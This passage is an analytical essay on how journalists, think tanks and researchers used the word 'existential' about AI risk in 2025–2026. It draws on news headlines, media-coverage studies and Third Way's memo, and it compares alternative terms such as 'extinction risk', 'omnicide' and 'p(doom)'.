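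To test dilution directly, the researchers could first show half the participants ordinary headlines about the existential crises of baseball, Bitcoin and French dressing, and show the other half the same headlines with "serious" in place of "existential". That makes eight groups. With about 400 people in each, the researchers could usually detect a difference between 50 and 40 per cent, and the total of 3,200 is smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's last sample. The columnists who complained about overuse would have their first real evidence if participants who had read the "existential" headlines then took the scientists' "existential threat" less seriously, but reacted to "human extinction" as much as everyone else.

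## How "existential" has been used of AI since 2024, and what people propose instead

When the fear that AI might wipe out humanity returned to the news in September 2026, several headlines about it did not use the word "existential". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported the estimate of a safety researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) wrote for Scripps News that AI "could kill the entire human species". CBS News, in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, and The News International, in *AI's dark side* (2026), asked the same question in almost the same words.

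Other writers kept "existential", but they didn't all use it of humanity.

### Six uses from autumn 2026

Five pieces of journalism and one university commentary, all from September to November 2026, show some of the ways people now use "existential" about AI. The sample is small and was picked by hand because each item contains the word, so it can't show how often writers use it or which sense is most common.

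Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, identified who was threatened in the headline itself, which in full ends with "to humanity" on NPR. The summary below it mentioned fears of AI "wiping out humanity", which made "existential" hard to misunderstand.

Mills (2026) interviewed Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick for Axios in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. She used "existential risk" in her opening sentence and again in a question, without defining it. Mollick supplied a meaning when he described the panic about AI as "it's going to kill us all". Neither mentioned a catastrophe that humanity might survive.

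Two items, the joke in The Information and the report on Yahoo's Jim Lanzone, were about publishers. The report's headline changed Lanzone's "existential issue" to an "'Existential' Threat", with only the adjective in quotation marks. This small change makes the word sound more literal, because an "existential issue" might just be a very hard problem, whereas a threat has to be a threat of something.

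*Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) described the mood among mathematicians after AI models solved open problems at the forefront of their subject. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, sent its president a letter asking for the declaration of an AI "emergency", and another 500 mathematicians later endorsed it. On 29 October about 300 scholars met at the Society's London headquarters to discuss mathematics in the age of AI, and 700 more took part online.

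Mathematics can't cease to exist in the way a company can, since its theorems will still be true. But people might stop proving new ones, or nobody might pay them to. If the headline meant that, it used "existential" in the relative sense. If it meant only that mathematicians face an upheaval, the word was an intensifier. The article used a different word for the danger to the species, so readers could easily tell the two dangers apart. Its introduction said that AI's own developers feared "human extinction", and the text cited warnings by AI executives of a 10 per cent chance of this within a decade.

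The headline of *AI's existential crisis* (2026), by Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter, seems to say that AI is having the crisis. The summary says that AI companies are warning of "the existential risks of their own technology". Humanity is the most likely victim, but neither the headline nor the summary says so.

The table applies the three questions from Bostrom's definition to all six.

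| Item | What is under threat? | Would it cease to exist? | Could it recover? | Sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brumfiel | Humanity | Yes | No | Extinction-only |
| Mills | "Us all" | Yes | No | Extinction-only |
| The Information | Publishers | Yes | Probably not | Relative |
| The report on Yahoo | Publishers | Possibly | Probably not | Relative |
| Luckhurst | Mathematics | Perhaps, as a human profession | Perhaps | Relative, or possibly intensifier |
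| Mittelstadt and Wachter | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |

That makes three relative uses, two extinction-only uses and one that is unclear. None is clearly technical, and none is plainly an intensifier.

None of the six applied "existential" to jobs, software firms, schools or elections. The sample is too small for this to mean much, but writers on some of these subjects had other words available. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* clearly distinguished the end of humanity from "AI taking their jobs". Mollick told Axios that AI was "damaging schools" and that changes to people's jobs could "feel catastrophic or exciting". Writers on software companies had a new word, "SaaSpocalypse", from SaaS, the abbreviation for software that customers rent by subscription. Henriques (2026) argued in Fortune, in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, that the panic about these firms had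 been misguided.

Within a month, "apocalypse" had been used for both a scare about software companies and the death of everyone on Earth. If reporters stopped using "existential", any strong word that replaced it could weaken in the same way.

### How much AI news is about extinction?

Mollick's complaint that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" is partly a claim about news coverage, which researchers have measured for an earlier period. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and to summarise each harm or risk in one sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060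 summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
| --- | --- |
| Societal risks, such as job losses and deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

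An article could count in more than one category. The 7.2 per cent comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles collected. Economic risks appeared in 25.3 per cent of the 16,312, so Mollick's subject, jobs, received over three times as much coverage as existential risk. That may have changed by the time he spoke, since the data end two years earlier. The researchers also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls.

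Allaham and colleagues defined existential risks as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation. Their definition is broader than extinction but doesn't match the technical sense, because civilisation might recover from a collapse. They classed governments' authoritarian use of AI as a societal risk, so an article about a permanent world dictatorship could have been put in that category.

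The instructions for GPT-4o, as printed in the paper's appendix, also mistakenly define "existential_threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, accountability and transparency. That is nearly the same as the definition of ethical risks, and someone probably pasted it into the wrong place. If GPT-4o did receive those instructions, it seems to have relied on the category's name instead, because it found 95 per cent of the summaries that the researchers had classed as existential. The researchers thought a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential belonged in other categories. Correcting for both kinds of error would reduce its total from 1,647 summaries to roughly 1,300, so the true share of articles is probably a little below 6 per cent.

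The accident is also weak evidence of how people use the word. GPT-4o learned from a large amount of human writing, and the phrase "existential threats" was apparently enough to make it connect AI with the end of humanity, even when the definition beside it was about something else.

A second paper shows how much these percentages depend on the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared six countries using a classification with no separate category for extinction. An AI that escapes human control shared a category with a chatbot with flimsy safeguards. In the US, 20 per cent of articles about AI's harms touched on that category, but it would be badly wrong to quote this figure as the share of stories about extinction. Right-leaning outlets in the US sample concentrated on dangers such as the annihilation of humankind, while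 left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable products, though the paper supports this difference with examples rather than counts.

In August 2026, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans published a still larger study in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, covering 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets from 2018 onwards. Their software represented each word as a long list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and then looked for clusters, which the researchers named. The words closest to the centre of the Twitter cluster named "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Two of the five suggest killing or destruction, but a takeover needn't kill anyone, so people on Twitter may have had more than extinction in mind.

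Another cluster is named "Existentialism", but its five nearest words are four forms of "answer" and "scarier", which have no obvious connection with the philosophy. "Existential" isn't among the five nearest words in either cluster. The study therefore shows which ideas appeared together up to mid-2024, but not what people meant by "existential".

### Third Way's advice to Democrats

*Was It Something I Said?*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way dated 22 August 2025, lists more than 40 words and phrases for Democrats to avoid in public. It is addressed to "All Who Wish to Stop Donald Trump and MAGA". The list includes "existential threat to [climate, the planet, democracy, the economy]" under "Seminar Room Language", along with "postmodernism" and "heuristic".

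Third Way thought that phrases like these sound superior. It wrote that to voters they mean "I'm smarter and more concerned about important issues than you", and imply that the voters' own worries are small. Meredith Whittaker had made a similar complaint, from a very different position, about Geoffrey Hinton's use of "existential". Both believed the word suggests that some people's troubles don't matter much.

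The memo's evidence is thin. Third Way had conducted or read many hours of focus groups without hearing a voter volunteer any of the phrases, except to mock Democrats. This shows that voters don't talk that way, but people understand many words they never use. Third Way also wrote that "studies show" unfamiliar words make the brain's distrust signals more active, but it didn't name a study. The surge in dictionary searches for "existential" after Joe Biden used it in 2019 is better evidence that the word puzzles people. Third Way admitted that it had used some of the listed phrases in its own papers, and said it wasn't trying to ban them.

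The square brackets in the memo make the phrase a template, so a politician can insert the planet one day and the economy the next. One of the four suggestions, the climate, doesn't fit, because climate change is usually the threat, and the climate would still exist after several degrees of warming. The word "existential" makes this substitution easy because anything that exists can face an existential threat, whereas extinction happens to species and bankruptcy to people and companies.

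### What to say instead

People who study these dangers also have reason to care about wording. In the 2020 report ARCHES, Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned that communication failures could hinder work on existential safety.

No substitute covers exactly the same outcomes as the technical term.

| Wording | Everyone dies | A dictatorship rules the world forever | Civilisation collapses, then recovers |
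| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Existential risk", technical sense | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Extinction risk" | Yes | No | No |
| "Omnicide" | Yes | No | No |
| "Global catastrophic risk" | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| "p(doom)" | Yes | Depends on the speaker | Depends on the speaker |
| "Everyone dies" | Yes | No | No |

"Extinction risk" is the best term when the speaker means extinction. Others also seem to keep the term when they repeat the claim. In September 2026, more than three years after the CAIS statement, The News International still described it as a statement on "AI extinction risk". The article was less faithful to the statement's wording on priorities. The statement called for AI risk to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, while the article said the signatories wanted "the same level of urgency" for AI, which is still a claim about priorities.

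The term "extinction risk" leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives. A government that prepared only for extinction might do nothing about a surveillance system that no later generation could overthrow. "Human extinction" is also clearer than "extinction" alone, because one survey respondent took "risk of extinction from AI" to mean that AI might die out.

"Omnicide" means the killing of everyone. It names the victim, and it would be hard to use for anything trivial. But few readers know the word, so a reporter would have to explain it, and could just use the explanation instead. The word also resembles "homicide" and "genocide", which have perpetrators, so it suggests that someone or something set out to kill us. Many people who worry about AI think it might kill everyone as a side effect.

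"Global catastrophic risk" makes clear that the harm is worldwide, and suits officials who have to prepare for disasters of many sizes. But it doesn't indicate whether humanity would recover, which Bostrom considered the most important thing about a disaster. "Catastrophic" may not be a calmer word than "existential", either. One AI professional, whom Anthis and colleagues call Sergio, told them that he finds "catastrophic" and other "big sounding words" too alarming and stops paying attention altogether when he hears them.

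"p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, is popular among people who work on AI. Its advantage is that it asks for a number, so a person who says 1 per cent and a person who says 50 per cent can see that they disagree. But the number hides any disagreement about what "doom" is. Three figures of around 10 per cent appeared in the autumn of 2026, and they didn't all measure the same thing:

- Luckhurst cited AI executives' warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the next decade.
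- The headline in Tom's Hardware gave a chance of "more than 10%" that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years. "Could" makes this ambiguous, since it might be the chance that AI does kill everyone or the chance that it becomes able to.
- *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gave the median answer of 241 AI models to a survey question on existential risk, which is a broader outcome than extinction.

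The AI models' estimates varied far less than those of human experts. The middle 90 per cent ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, and nearly all the models' outputs gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models were trained on much of the same human writing and may be reproducing its most common figure. A headline that called all three numbers "p(doom)" would make them seem to confirm each other.

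The remaining option is an ordinary sentence. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states who would die and under what condition in six simple words. But it expresses certainty, so somebody who puts the chance at 10 per cent can't honestly repeat it, and a reporter can use it only as the authors' opinion. It also leaves the book to explain that "it" is a superintelligent AI.

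Even the authors' own organisation, MIRI, doesn't always write so plainly. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) predicts that if people develop smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe", a phrase that could also describe a record flood. Readers learn how much worse this catastrophe would be from the next sentence, which quotes the CAIS statement on the "risk of extinction".

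Campaigners can also list the outcomes separately. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement described concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom and control to human extinction. If it had called them all "existential", readers wouldn't have known whether to worry about their jobs or their lives. A list is fairer to signatories who fear different things, but it is also easier to cut, and a reporter with room for one item has to choose between unemployment and extinction.

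Anthis and colleagues suggest that people shorten messages about AI as they pass them on, and that "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" can become "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors instead of slowing anyone down. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky's warnings were critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They didn't measure how often this happens, but AI Impacts' survey question also lost its words about permanent disempowerment by the time it reached the newspapers. A good substitute for "existential risk" therefore has to stay accurate when shortened. "Everyone dies" is accurate if the claim is that everyone will die. A writer who means both extinction and the permanent loss of potential has to spell out both.

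### A rule for reporters

A reporter can avoid most of these problems by naming what would end, saying whether it could recover, and keeping the source's own word. Paraphrases can change the meaning, as when "alongside" became "on a par" in 2023. A reporter should keep "extinction" if the source used it, and can quote "existential" and then explain it.

Mills opened the Axios interview with Ethan Mollick by writing that the industry's "obsession with existential risk" was diverting attention from more immediate threats. A clearer version would be "Ethan Mollick told Axios that the AI industry's obsession with existential risk, by which he meant AI killing everyone, is diverting attention from threats such as job losses." This keeps Mollick's term and adds the meaning he gave it. It doesn't need to mention recovery, because no one would survive.

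The headline "Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?" could become "Could AI end mathematics as a human profession?" Readers would then know what might disappear, and mathematicians would know what they had to argue about. The article could then ask whether people could take up the subject again after a generation in which few had trained in it. It could still quote any mathematician who called the threat "existential."

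The sentence about AI companies warning of "the existential risks of their own technology" is harder to rewrite, because the companies might mean extinction, a permanent loss of human control or both. "AI companies warn that their own technology could kill everyone" is clearer, but accurate only if they said that. If they said only "existential", the reporter has to ask them what they meant.
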